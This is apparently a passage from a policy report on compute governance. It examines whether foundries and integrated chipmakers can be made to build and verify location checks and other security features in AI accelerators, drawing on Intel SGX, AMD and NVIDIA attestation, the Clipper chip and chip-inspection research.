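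A priority order determines which customer a company serves first, not what it puts in the products it sells to everyone else. The government could order chips with a governance feature for its own use, but Commerce's rules generally let a supplier turn down a priority order for something it doesn't supply. Priority orders would be more useful if NVIDIA's excuse for not adding a new security block was that it couldn't get test wafers, because the government could try to have those wafers made first.

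Most of the queue, however, is in Taiwan. Export rules only restrict what TSMC ships from there, but a priority order requires it to make chips for one customer before another, and an American court has no practical way to enforce that at a Taiwanese factory. The US government would need Taiwan's help or would have to threaten TSMC with some other penalty. Such a threat could damage a relationship that the United States depends on for most of its AI chips.

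TSMC's American subsidiary is much easier to reach. Its first Arizona plant has made 4-nanometre chips since late 2024, and its second should start production in the third quarter of 2027, according to UDN's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026). But as of September 2026, TSMC reportedly had to fly its Arizona wafers to Taiwan for packaging. A priority order in Arizona would therefore produce unpackaged chips rather than finished accelerators, unless Intel or a contractor such as Amkor could package them in the United States. TSMC plans two American packaging plants of its own.

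The government could also send a priority order to NVIDIA, which would then have to serve certain buyers first from whatever TSMC delivered. That would help the government obtain chips, but it would not increase TSMC's capacity or add a feature to the chips.

### Does dependence prevent enforcement?

A designer's dependence on its foundry can make enforcement impossible when a rule requires a part the foundry doesn't offer or sets a deadline too short for a redesign. Regulators can avoid both problems by specifying functions rather than components and by giving enough notice. Dependence is a weak excuse for omitting features that need only ordinary logic and the kind of fuses NVIDIA already uses.

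There is better evidence that dependence on a foundry gives governments leverage over designers, especially small ones. The current shortage makes it cheaper for TSMC to refuse a small designer, because another customer is waiting for the wafers. Refusing NVIDIA would put about a fifth of TSMC's revenue at risk. The leverage over small designers would weaken if TSMC's capacity caught up with demand, since each refusal would then leave a production line idle.

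Switching foundries would not necessarily let a designer avoid rules requiring governance features. Intel is an American company and Samsung relies on American chipmaking tools, so the United States could apply similar rules to both.

Governments can also offer capacity instead of threatening to withhold it. A US defence programme called RAMP-C paid NVIDIA and others to run test chips on Intel's 18A process (James, 2026, *Intel closes out RAMP-C production pilot*). The funding did not guarantee large orders, and Reuters reported in December 2025 that NVIDIA had stopped testing 18A. But a similar programme could pay for test chips that carry a new fuse, tamper sensor or memory. If the part worked, designers could no longer object that nobody had proven it on their foundry's process.

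## Are integrated manufacturers easier to bind?

Integrated manufacturers should be easier to bind than fabless designers, at least when it comes to assigning the duty and building the feature, though past attempts to build similar features into chips only partly support this. A government could send one order to one company. Because that company owns its factory, it can't blame a foundry for the lack of a suitable fuse, and it doesn't have to compete with other designers for wafers.

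### Who can copy a chip's key?

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA have all had to give each chip a secret key. A smuggler who copied a GPU's key could load it onto a small computer in Singapore and send the GPU to China. The computer would then pass all of the GPU's location checks.

Intel introduced Software Guard Extensions (SGX) in 2015. SGX lets a program keep data in a protected part of memory that other software on the machine can't read, and lets a distant customer confirm that the processor is genuine. Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Intel SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, a paper by Intel engineers, explain how the processor gets its identity:

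1. During production, each processor receives two root keys in its fuses. One protects data that the processor stores, and the other, the Provisioning Root Key, establishes its identity.
2. Intel keeps a copy of the Provisioning Root Key.
3. The processor derives a signing key from the Provisioning Root Key. Intel derives the same signing key from its copy and publishes a certificate for it.
4. When a customer challenges the machine, the signing key vouches for a further key that signs the reply. The customer can trace the certificates back to Intel.

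Sources disagree about whether Intel ever knows the other root key. According to *SinClave* (2023), a paper on SGX security, the processor generates this key itself and Intel never knows it. But in a support article last reviewed in July 2024, Intel says it "removes all traces of the key from its systems" after burning it into the fuses. Intel could only remove the key if it had been on its systems, so the company probably does handle it briefly, and customers have to trust Intel to delete it.

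In this arrangement, Intel is the only company known to have had access to the keys during production. This keeps contractors away from them, but it also means a few dishonest employees, or one secret government order, could be enough to get the keys copied.

Intel later moved part of the process out of the factory. A server with several processors needs a single identity, so the processors generate new shared keys at random, sometimes after the customer has taken delivery. The server then sends copies of the shared provisioning keys to a registration service, which checks the processors and issues certificates. Johnson and colleagues note that a server can use only one registration service at a time and must delete its keys to switch. A regulator who wanted an independent registry would therefore have to replace Intel's rather than run one alongside it.

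AMD designs server processors, but TSMC makes them. AMD's equivalent technology encrypts the memory of each virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a server with others. *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (AMD, 2025) describes a signing key unique to each combination of chip and firmware version. To get a certificate for the key, a customer sends the chip's identification number and the firmware's version numbers to AMD's online service, which generates the certificate on request.

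A customer's certificate request doesn't include a public key from the chip, and customers can request certificates for firmware that AMD hasn't released yet. AMD must therefore be able to work out the chip's public key by itself, which almost certainly means it keeps the chip's secret or something derived from it. Although AMD is fabless, it seems to have much the same power to impersonate its chips as Intel has to impersonate its own.

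It is less clear who else could copy an AMD key. Documentation on Docs.rs, a site for programmers, says an older AMD identity key is stored in the chip's fuses, but neither it nor the AMD specification identifies the company that puts the secret there. PolicyRisk's *AMD*, which quotes the company's filing, reports that other firms do nearly all of AMD's assembly and final testing, at sites in China, Malaysia and Taiwan. If AMD's keys are loaded during final testing, staff at one of these sites might be able to copy them. They could not do so if each chip generated its own key, or if AMD had the keys loaded earlier, while the chips were still on the wafer.

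NVIDIA has published even less about its GPUs. In *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) had to reconstruct the H100's security system from patents, presentations and their own experiments. The patents describe an identity key that is written into a fuse during silicon manufacturing, presumably at TSMC or a test contractor, and that only one security controller on the chip can read. Gu and colleagues couldn't establish which of two controllers signs the attestation report, because the patents and an NVIDIA presentation disagree. NVIDIA claims in the white paper by Nertney that no other copy of the key survives manufacturing and, if so, it keeps less than Intel does.

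NVIDIA is more open about the switches that connect GPUs within a rack. According to its documentation, a certificate authority at the company's headquarters certifies another for each manufacturing facility, which in turn certifies individual devices. NVIDIA says that only the device itself has its private key. A dishonest facility therefore shouldn't be able to copy a real switch's key, but it might certify a fake switch. NVIDIA could presumably then revoke that facility's authority without affecting devices from other facilities.

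| Product | Who makes it | Who certifies it | Does the designer keep a copy of the identity secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel processors with SGX | Intel | Intel | Yes |
| AMD server processors | Mainly TSMC | AMD | Almost certainly, judging by how it issues certificates |
| NVIDIA H100 | TSMC | NVIDIA | No, according to NVIDIA |
| NVIDIA rack switches | Several manufacturing facilities | An authority for each facility, under NVIDIA's | No, according to NVIDIA |

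Owning a factory therefore doesn't determine whether a company keeps a copy of the keys. But integrated production reduces the number of outsiders who handle the chips before the keys are safely inside. A fabless designer can get much of the same protection by having each chip generate its own key, so that contractors see only the public half. A regulator could require this of either kind of company.

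A duty to certify only chips that carry a required feature is equally easy to impose on Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, because all three are American companies that control their own certificates. The United States could order AMD to comply even if TSMC made the chips in Taiwan and a contractor tested them in Malaysia. A chip without the feature would still run, but it couldn't prove its identity to anyone who relied on AMD's certificates.

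### The Pentium III serial number

In January 1999 Intel announced that its next processor for personal computers, the Pentium III, would carry a unique 96-bit serial number that software could read. Intel expected online shops to use the number to recognise a customer's machine and large companies to use it to track their computers. No government had ordered the feature. Intel designed the chip and owned the factories, so it could add the number without asking a supplier.

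The opposition came from the public. Within days, two American privacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Junkbusters, called for a boycott because websites could use the number to track people online. Intel responded with software that switched the number off. The German computer magazine *c't* then reported that other software could switch it back on. In April 2000 Intel confirmed that it would leave the number out of its next generation of processors.

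The number would have made a poor governance feature because it was not secret and the processor didn't sign anything with it, so a program could report a false number to a remote server. Still, it was a working identifier in a mass-market chip, and Intel could add it easily because it owned the factory. A fabless designer could have done the same with ordinary fuses, but it would have needed a foundry or test contractor to write a different number into each chip.

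Intel could remove the number just as easily, because no law required it. Intel also dropped SGX from new desktop processors in 2021, though it kept the feature in its server range. People who bought the new desktop chips couldn't play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs on them, because the discs' copy protection depended on SGX.

Public opposition might matter less for AI accelerators, because a few large companies buy most of them and already accept monitoring software in their data centres. The nearest equivalent to the 1999 boycott would be foreign governments telling their companies to avoid the chips. An integrated manufacturer would be as exposed to this as a fabless designer.

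### The Clipper chip

The Clipper chip was the opposite case, because the US government specified the feature and several organisations shared the work. In April 1993, the government announced the chip, which would encrypt telephone calls against eavesdroppers but let police with legal authority listen in. The National Security Agency (NSA) developed the system. The American company Mykotronx designed the physical chip and VLSI Technology manufactured it, according to Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip*. Mykotronx then programmed the finished chips.

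Each chip had its own 80-bit key, and anyone with this key could decrypt the chip's calls. The government therefore split each key between two further organisations, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Treasury Department. *Key Escrowing Today* (Denning and Smid, 1994) describes the procedure in detail. Smid managed the programme and Denning was one of its outside reviewers, so they describe it from the inside and with some sympathy.

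The split used an operation called exclusive-or, written ⊕:

key = first half ⊕ second half

Each bit of the key is 1 if the matching bits in the two halves differ, and 0 otherwise. If the key is 1011 and the first half is 0110, the second half is 1101. Someone who has only the first half learns nothing about the key, because every possible key matches some second half.

The programming took place in a room built for classified work:

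1. NIST and the Treasury each sent an officer with sealed disks of random numbers.
2. A workstation combined the numbers from both agencies with random typing by the officers, and used the result to generate a stream of keys.
3. A separate machine wrote one key into each chip, along with an identification number and a second key common to all the chips.
4. The workstation split each chip's key, encrypted the halves and wrote them to two sets of disks.
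5. Each officer took one set back to a safe that needed two people to open it.

The officers watched the programming but weren't allowed to do it themselves. If either officer left the room, everyone had to leave, and only the two officers together could unlock it again.

The foundry didn't need to know the most sensitive details. The encryption method was classified, but an article hosted by EFF, an American digital-rights group, reports that the chip's masks were not. An ordinary foundry could therefore make the chips, and part of the secret method was added later in the secure room. Logic locking relies on the same division of work.

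The procedure was not especially slow or expensive. The programming machine could handle about 120 chips an hour, or just over a million a year if it ran around the clock. Crypto Museum gives an initial price of $16 for an unprogrammed chip and $26 for a programmed one. The extra $10 was a large part of the cost of a telephone chip, but even a hundred times that amount would add only a few per cent to the price of an AI accelerator that sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

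Clipper is good evidence that a divided supply chain can build a feature designed by a government. It is much weaker evidence that a government can require companies to build one, because the standard was voluntary and the government relied on incentives. It kept the encryption method classified so that nobody could offer it without the access feature, and it made Clipper products easier to export. Few buyers chose them, and the chip was defunct by 1996.

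The contractors, Mykotronx and VLSI Technology, were also willing because they were being paid to make the feature, while NVIDIA might see it as a threat to its sales. A reluctant designer could follow the specification but do as little as possible to make the feature reliable. Clipper's chips were also smaller and simpler than NVIDIA's, and the government controlled the specification from the start.

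Clipper's best-known technical flaw came from this specification, so an integrated manufacturer working from it would have built the same flaw. Each encrypted call carried a 128-bit field that police needed in order to recover that call's key. The receiving chip checked the field with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. The cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that a user could try random fields until the chip accepted one that was useless to the police. Denning and Smid put the average time at 42 minutes, which was too slow for a telephone call but fast enough for email on a related device.

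### Which companies are integrated now?

Clipper and the Pentium III are both from the 1990s, when many more companies designed and made their own advanced chips. Today Intel, Samsung and Huawei combine the two roles to different extents.

| Company | Product | Who makes the main silicon |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | Xeon 6+ server processor | Intel |
| Intel | Gaudi 3 AI accelerator | TSMC |
| Intel | Data Center GPU Max (2023) | TSMC for the computing silicon, Intel for the base beneath it |
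| Samsung | Exynos phone processors | Samsung |
| Samsung, as a foundry | Tesla's planned AI6 chip | Samsung, to Tesla's design |
| Huawei | Ascend AI accelerators | Mainly SMIC; TSMC for many earlier chips |

Intel's Data Center GPU Max doesn't fit either category. Intel designed it and assembled it from dozens of pieces of silicon, some from its own factories and some from TSMC. A root of trust could have been in either company's silicon. Intel announced another data-centre GPU, Crescent Island, in October 2025. If Intel makes the computing silicon for this or a later accelerator itself, it will become the kind of American integrated manufacturer that governments most want to regulate, and the Chip Security Act would apply to Intel much as it would to NVIDIA.

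Samsung designs and makes its own phone processors and memory, including the high-bandwidth memory that AI accelerators need. It isn't a major seller of data-centre accelerators of its own design, and in AI it mainly supplies other companies, as in its contract with Tesla. Samsung is based in South Korea, a US ally, and the United States could probably reach it in much the same way as it could reach TSMC.

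Huawei, by contrast, is moving towards control of its own manufacturing. It designs the Ascend chips through its subsidiary HiSilicon and, since losing legal access to TSMC, has depended mainly on SMIC, a separate Chinese foundry with state investors, to make them. In 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association warned that Huawei was building a network of factories under other companies' names. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that satellite images showed three new chip plants in Shenzhen. The newspaper said that Huawei ran one and that SiCarrier and SwaySure, two companies it linked to Huawei, ran the others. Huawei has denied controlling either company.

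Huawei also announced in September 2025 that its next Ascend chips would use its own high-bandwidth memory. These steps suggest that Huawei wants to be able to make an entire AI accelerator without a foreign supplier. Outsiders can't easily tell how far it has got, because the ownership of the plants is disputed and Huawei doesn't disclose which plant made each chip.

### A manufacturer beyond the government's reach

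When two companies make a chip, a government has two chances to find one it can control. The United States can put pressure on TSMC if a foreign designer ignores American rules but needs TSMC, and it could give orders to an American designer that used an uncooperative foreign foundry. With an integrated manufacturer, a government has only one chance, so it can control either the whole process or none of it.

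The United States has already imposed most of the sanctions it could threaten against Huawei. It put Huawei on its main export blacklist in 2019 and SMIC in 2020, though it can still tighten the restrictions, for example on chipmaking equipment. Huawei would gain nothing by adding an American location check to its chips unless the United States offered to lift some of the sanctions.

Huawei could build governance features into its chips, and may even find it easier than a fabless designer would. It has the engineers to add a signing circuit, and a company with its own factory could develop the fuses to go with it. But Huawei is not under any binding order to add them.

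This problem can arise without full integration. SMIC is a separate company from Huawei, but it is also beyond American control, and the Chinese government would be unlikely to let it refuse Huawei's orders at a foreign regulator's request. If Huawei moved production from SMIC to its own plants, the United States would lose little direct power over Huawei's Ascend chips, because it has little now, but it would lose some information, because SMIC publishes accounts and has other customers.

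China, by contrast, could order Huawei to include a feature at any time, and Huawei could not attribute a delay to a foreign foundry. A treaty between the United States and China would probably have to work this way, with each government giving orders to its own companies. The United States would then have difficulty confirming that Huawei had carried out Beijing's order.

Other countries could also set conditions for buyers. A government in the Gulf or South-East Asia could ban Ascend chips from its data centres unless they had a working location check. Huawei might accept this to win export sales, but it would have no reason to put the same feature in the chips it sells in China.

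### One company or several?

The strongest argument that integrated manufacturers are easier to bind is that they are easier to hold accountable. If a governance feature fails in an NVIDIA chip, NVIDIA might blame TSMC's fuses, TSMC might blame the layout, and the test contractor might show that its instructions never mentioned the feature. Intel couldn't shift blame this way for a chip it had designed, made and tested itself. A regulator could hold Intel responsible without first working out which step had gone wrong.

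An integrated manufacturer also doesn't need a supplier's agreement to add the feature. If it needs a new kind of memory, it can develop the memory and the chip together, while a fabless designer has to persuade its foundry that enough customers want the memory. This advantage matters for tamper sensors and new types of fuse, but barely affects features made from ordinary logic. It also depends on the company's factories working well, since a delay in Intel's manufacturing process, for example, would also delay the governance feature.

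In August 2025, the United States agreed to take a stake of about 10% in Intel. The stake came without a board seat, so it doesn't let the government dictate what goes into a chip. The agreement also gave the government the right to buy another 5% if Intel's share of its foundry business fell below 51%. This makes it more expensive for Intel to separate its factories from its designers, which helps preserve the integrated model.

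The best counterargument is that no independent supplier can refuse the work or report a problem. Suppose Intel made an accelerator and registered a million keys with a regulator, but produced 1.03 million working chips and sold the other 30,000 without keys. If TSMC had made the chips, its own count would have revealed the difference, but here both figures would come from Intel. Since 2024 Intel has accounted for its factories as a separate business that charges its product divisions for wafers, so two sets of internal records should exist, but the same executives are in charge of both.

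An AI accelerator still needs parts from elsewhere. Suppose that each of these chips used eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which Intel would have to buy. The 1.03 million chips would need 8.24 million stacks, while the registered million would need only 8 million. A regulator could ask the memory makers for their sales figures and notice the extra 240,000 stacks. This check would be rough, because Intel could explain the 3% gap as chips that failed after the memory was attached. It wouldn't work at all for a company that made its own memory, as Samsung does and Huawei intends to.

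A separate foundry is not a fully independent check either. TSMC would be reluctant to accuse NVIDIA, its largest customer, of cheating. But to help NVIDIA hide chips, TSMC would have to falsify its own records and risk losing access to American equipment. Two companies can conspire, but that would require more people than a conspiracy within one company, and any of them could inform the regulator.

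Integration makes a modest difference to a government that can already give orders to both designer and foundry. Intel would be somewhat easier than NVIDIA to regulate and hold responsible, but its production figures would be harder to confirm. A regulator could make up for this by stationing an outside auditor at Intel's test lines, much as NIST and the Treasury sent officers to watch the Clipper chips being programmed. The auditor would count the chips that passed and compare the total with the number of keys Intel had registered. A government that can't give orders to an integrated company also can't stop its production through a supplier, and an auditor could enter the factory only with the permission of the state that controls it.

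## Who can check that the feature is in the finished silicon?

An auditor at a test line can count the chips that leave a factory, but counting them doesn't show whether they contain a governance feature or whether it works. Someone also has to examine the design, the silicon or the behaviour of the finished chip. The foundry can check first, because it receives the layout before it makes the chips.

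### What a foundry can learn from a layout

A layout file is a very long list of shapes, sorted by layer. TSMC doesn't learn what the circuits do from its routine checks or transistor counts. Designers build signature checkers and video decoders from the same few hundred kinds of standard cell (a small ready-made group of transistors, such as a single logic gate), and the shapes don't identify a circuit as one or the other.

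Licensed blocks are an exception because many carry a text tag. TSMC (2001) announced that it had become the first chip manufacturer to track such blocks. The block's vendor puts the tag in a previously unused layer of the layout file. TSMC's software reads the tag when it scans the file to make masks, and links the tag to production records. TSMC can then warn customers, before it makes any masks, if their design uses an outdated version of a block. If the customer agrees, TSMC can also report how many working chips with that block come from each wafer or factory. Vendors use the data to calculate royalties.

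According to SemiWiki, a chip industry website, a tag lists the vendor, the block and the results of TSMC's quality assessment. TSMC collects usage records from its customers' layouts and publishes a summary of which blocks are in volume production, according to its *IP Alliance* page. Intel's *IP Alliance* page describes a very similar system for its foundry customers.

A regulator could also use this system. For example, the US Commerce Department could approve a location-check block and give it a tag. TSMC would then look for the tag in the layout of every AI chip and report how many chips it made with the block. TSMC would not have to understand the block, and the designer would have to reveal very little else about its chip.

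A tag is easy to remove, however. The engineer Bill Martin warned that anyone with a block's source code could delete its tag by removing a few lines of text (Aycinena, 2013, *Bill Martin*). Accellera's *Intellectual Property (IP) Tagging Working Group*, which developed a standard for carrying such tags through to the final layout, is now inactive. Checking for a tag can't prove whether the block is present, because a designer could remove the tag and keep the block, or attach the tag to an altered copy or to something else.

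The foundry could settle this by comparing the shapes as well. Siemens sells a tool that compares a block in a layout with a reference copy, layer by layer, including any wires that pass over it. The company says the tool catches subtle changes that the routine checks would miss. The comparison works for a "hard" block, which the vendor delivers as finished geometry. A "soft" block arrives as source code, and design software arranges its gates differently in every chip, often mixed with gates from neighbouring circuits, so the foundry has no fixed pattern to look for.

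If regulators want foundries to check for a feature, they should therefore ask for a hard block. Petrie's off-switch might suit this approach well, because a designer could draw the security block once and repeat it 10,000 times, and the foundry could count the copies. But a hard block fits only one manufacturing process, so for each new process someone would have to redraw the block and the regulator would have to approve it again.

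Even an exact match doesn't show that the chip uses the block. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, that a root of trust could be a decoy, present on the chip but not functionally connected to the rest of it. The foundry could confirm that wires lead out of the block, but it would need to understand the surrounding circuits to confirm that the chip depends on the signals those wires carry. Only the designer can easily explain those circuits.

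### Comparing the silicon with the layout

A regulator that distrusts the foundry can buy a finished chip, take it apart under a microscope and compare it with the layout. In 2023 Endres Puschner, Steffen Becker and colleagues in Bochum, Germany, tested how well this works. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes their experiment on four chips, made on 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes. The team had the original layouts because their colleague Thorben Moos had designed the chips during his doctorate. Nobody could alter the finished chips, so Moos made small changes to the layouts instead, creating the same kind of mismatch as if a factory had printed something different from the design. His colleagues didn't know what he had changed or where.

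The team used chemicals and mechanical tools to expose the lowest layers of each chip, took several thousand images with a scanning electron microscope, and lined them up with the layout. Software then compared the two, one standard cell at a time. On the 28-nanometre chip, a speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells.

The software found 37 of the 40 changes. It caught every change on the 90-, 65- and 40-nanometre chips and missed three at 28 nanometres. Becker told COMPAMED, a trade fair for medical suppliers, that the software had found all the added cells on all four chips and that the three changes it missed were among six extremely small replacements. It also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells.

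The misses matter less for governance features than they might seem to. If a foundry left out a 9,000-gate signature checker, thousands of cells would be missing or different, and the software would almost certainly detect that. If someone instead disabled the checker by changing a few cells, the change would be much harder to detect.

The false alarms could be a bigger problem. One alarm per 3,000 cells was manageable on these chips, but a chip with a billion cells would produce more than 300,000 alarms at the same rate. An inspector could avoid most of them by examining only the security block and its connections, since a block of 9,000 cells would produce about three alarms.

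Three years later, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, applied better software to the same images and found all 40 planted changes. The original images had therefore contained enough detail, even at 28 nanometres. The new software also raised fewer false alarms on three of the four chips, but more on the 65-nanometre chip because of bright spots in the images. Some cells with different functions still look alike in such images, so a clean result can't rule out every change.

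A 28-nanometre process is very old by the standards of AI chips. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) reviews 187 papers on recovering circuits from hardware. Most of the papers that involved taking chips apart and named the manufacturing process covered processes between 180 and 28 nanometres. Only four covered the type of transistor introduced around 2012, and none covered the newest type, introduced around 2022. Nobody has publicly repeated the Bochum experiment on anything like a current AI chip.

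Commercial and government laboratories can probably do more than the published research shows. TechInsights, for example, recognised TSMC's silicon inside a Huawei accelerator, though identifying a manufacturer is much easier than checking every cell. Karadağ and colleagues write that the equipment costs millions of dollars and that most practical work takes place in national security and supply-chain assurance. When a contractor's tools and data are proprietary, they add, a government agency can't independently check the results and has to take them on trust. Even the public research is hard to check, and they could reproduce the key results of only seven of the 187 papers. A regulator could test a laboratory as the Bochum team tested itself, by giving it chips and a layout with secret changes and seeing how many of the changes it finds.

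X-rays could in principle be used to inspect a chip without destroying it. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) cites an experiment that imaged chips from a 16-nanometre process at a resolution of 18.9 nanometres. But Dorschel and colleagues point out that non-destructive methods so far either need a synchrotron (a large particle accelerator) or produce coarser images. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) presents a laboratory instrument that can image features 160 nanometres across, and describes the chip industry as having no great options for rapid, non-destructive imaging in-house at resolutions below 500 nanometres. The finest wires in a leading AI chip are roughly ten times narrower than the features that instrument can image, so for now a detailed inspection destroys the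 chip.

### Working out what the circuit does

If the silicon matches the layout, the inspector knows that the foundry printed what the designer sent. A designer that left out the feature, or connected it badly, would still pass this check. To catch this without the designer's help, the inspector would have to work out from the images what the circuit is meant to do.

Karadağ and colleagues describe how specialists do this. They trace the wires and identify the gates to recover a netlist, which looks like a "sea of gates". They divide the gates into groups, work out what each group does, such as adding or storing numbers, and reconstruct the procedure that the groups carry out together. Finally, someone interprets that procedure in context, for instance by recognising it as a licence check. Software can help with the early stages, but nobody has automated the whole sequence, and experts still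 do the last step by hand. Almost all the available software also assumes an error-free netlist, which real images never produce.

Making the designer disclose the source code for the security block would be far easier. The inspector could read and test the code, then check only that the silicon matches it. Baker and colleagues list this last check as an open research problem. One approach is to rerun the design software and see whether it produces the same layout, but the software doesn't always give the same result twice. Running it also takes a lot of computing power, since companies use 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores at once on a single modern design. Both problems would be smaller for one block than for a whole chip.

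### How many chips must an inspector test?

Chips made from the same masks share a layout, so an inspector who destroys one learns the layout of all the others. In practice the inspector would want several chips, because preparing a sample can damage it. They would include at least one from each set of masks, because a designer often revises its masks during a product's life and two factories making the same chip use separate sets. The foundry records which masks produced which wafers.

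Keys and fuse settings differ from chip to chip, so confirming that one chip was properly activated doesn't show that the next one was. The inspector has to send each chip a challenge and check the signed reply, a test that doesn't damage the chip.

If it isn't practical to test every chip, the inspector can test a random sample. Suppose that a fraction p of all the chips lack a working feature and the inspector tests n of them. Each test has a probability of 1 − p of picking a good chip, so the probability of finding at least one bad chip is

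P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips are bad and the inspector tests 300, the chance of finding at least one bad chip is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The size of the whole batch hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample.

| Share of chips without a working feature | Number in a batch of one million | Chance that 300 tests find at least one | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
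| 5% | 50,000 | Over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 3% | 29,956 |

Whether 300 tests are enough depends on what the regulator wants to prevent. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs. If a batch of a million chips included that many without the feature, 300 tests would probably find at least one. They would probably miss a smuggler who had obtained only a few hundred.

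The calculation also assumes that the test always recognises a bad chip. If it recognised only half of them, the probability in the main example would fall from 95% to 78%. Some chips will also fail because of accidental faults. If 0.5% of chips had a key with such a fault, an inspector who tested 300 would expect to find one or two, so a single failure should lead to more tests rather than an accusation.

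A more serious weakness is that a random sample can include only declared chips. It can show that those chips work as promised, but only production records or intelligence can reveal undeclared ones. The inspector should also choose the sample, because a manufacturer would pick good chips.

In *Part III* of their work on flexHEG, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest extensively testing about one in 1,000 finished devices. If someone had slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. (Their footnote describes the formula as the chance that none is sampled, but their conclusion is right.) With 3,000 compromised devices, the chance would be 95%. At $30,000 each, a price Baker and colleagues cite for an H100, a sample of 1,000 chips from a batch of a million would be worth $30 million, or 0.1% of the batch's value. Most of those chips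 would survive, since Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors could reserve the most expensive imaging for a few.

A correct reply to a challenge shows only that the feature worked at that moment. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) warns that hidden circuits can stay inactive during routine tests and that a chip with altered firmware can still appear to behave normally. A regulator therefore needs several kinds of check.

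| Check | What it can show | What it leaves open | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading tags and comparing blocks in the layout | The approved block is in the design | Whether the chip uses it, and whether the foundry printed this layout | Foundry |
| Taking a chip apart | The silicon matches the layout | Whether the other chips have working keys | Specialist laboratory with the layout |
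| Reviewing the source code | The feature does what it should | Whether the silicon matches the code | Regulator or outside experts |
| Sending a signed challenge | This chip has a key and the feature responds | Whether hidden circuits or copied keys undermine it | Anyone with access to the chip and a trusted list of public keys |
| Comparing chip counts with registered keys | Some chips may be missing from the records | Where those chips went | Regulator, using the manufacturer's figures |

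### When states distrust each other's factories

All these checks are easier when the inspector can trust somebody. The US government can order NVIDIA to provide a layout and punish it for providing a false one. Under a treaty between the United States and China, each side would have to check chips the other side's companies had designed and were operating. Baker and colleagues point out that a government could coordinate a chip's designer, manufacturer, cloud provider and users against the inspector, which rules out most of the usual ways of gaining confidence.

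This is the main objection to relying on the chip itself for verification between rivals. A signature is convincing only if the chip is honest, and the inspected country's companies might have copied the key or added a hidden circuit. Baker and colleagues include untrusted supply chains among the "severe, unsolved" security challenges for on-chip verification. They think the problem can perhaps be solved, but the work would be extensive:

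1. The designer discloses the relevant parts of its design, or uses an open-source one.
2. Inspectors choose chips at random, remove their layers, scan them, and confirm that they match the disclosed design.
3. Experts from both sides search the design for flaws and backdoors.
4. If they find any, the parties update the firmware, cancel the affected keys or stop relying on that hardware.

A chip can have up to 100 layers, so the second step could be slow. Inspectors could save time by scanning all the layers at once, using a separate chip for each, but this destroys far more chips. They could also limit the inspection to the security module, but this works only if nothing outside the module can bypass it.

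A distrusted designer causes problems that a distrusted factory doesn't. The designer normally signs a chip's firmware, so it could approve a malicious update after the inspection. Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties would need a secure way to cancel the designer's signing keys. The designer also usually publishes the reference values that a verifier compares with a chip's attestation report, and those values could describe dishonest firmware. The two sides could instead produce the values together by simulating a correct start-up on equipment that neither could use to steal the other's secrets. The designer might also understate its chip's speed to hide some of its computing capacity. Inspectors could detect a large understatement by comparing the chip with a familiar one.

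The inspected country would have the opposite worry, that the feature might spy on it or switch off its chips. Aarne and Petrie recall the speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest three ways to agree on a design. The parties could review an existing one, with its designers justifying every choice. They could develop a new one together, which would make it harder for anyone to insert a subtle flaw. Or each side could supply its own security processor, with every device containing both and locking itself if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one processor would be of little use without a matching backdoor in the other. Two processors would cost more, but Aarne and Petrie think the proposal could remain viable if the overhead rose from, say, 5% to 10% of the chip's price.

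Factories might not follow the agreed design, so Aarne and Petrie propose close supervision of production, especially for the guarantee processors that would monitor AI chips. Factories would have security cameras and representatives of each major bloc on site. Production machines might require an international official's permission to make a different design. A party other than the manufacturer would test every processor, and processors would be assigned to test sites at random so that a corrupt factory couldn't send compromised ones to a corrupt tester. Customers would also receive a random assortment of finished devices, so that nobody could knowingly buy a compromised batch.

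Aarne and Petrie argue that even an imperfect version of this system would make production a harder target than devices already in use. That is plausible for a small security processor with its own production line, but much less so for AI chips. TSMC makes thousands of different products, so it could hardly lock its machines to one design, and many of its customers would object to foreign inspectors and cameras near their products. This is a good reason to put the guarantee processor on a separate chip, even though building it into the AI chip would make it more secure against the chip's owner.

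Inspectors would also need to know which chips, facilities and machines exist. Aarne and Petrie propose registers of devices with the feature, of AI chips without it, and of data centres, chip factories and some chipmaking machines. Inspectors would check each register through random visits. At a factory, they would look for production lines making unregistered AI chips and confirm that each registered machine was still on its assigned line. The register of older chips could start as a census based on chip companies' sales records. Coverage would be good because a few large companies own most AI chips. But a government could order companies to falsify their records, so no census could prove that a secret data centre didn't exist.

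Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold, as long as a handful of plants make nearly all AI chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips rather than searching for hidden data centres, partly because the chip supply chain is so narrow. Inspectors would locate the chips once, by monitoring the factories or by counting chips in data centres, and then use cameras to check that they stayed there. This requires no governance feature. A chip that proved its own location would spare the owner most of these visits, but someone who extracted its key could fake the proof.

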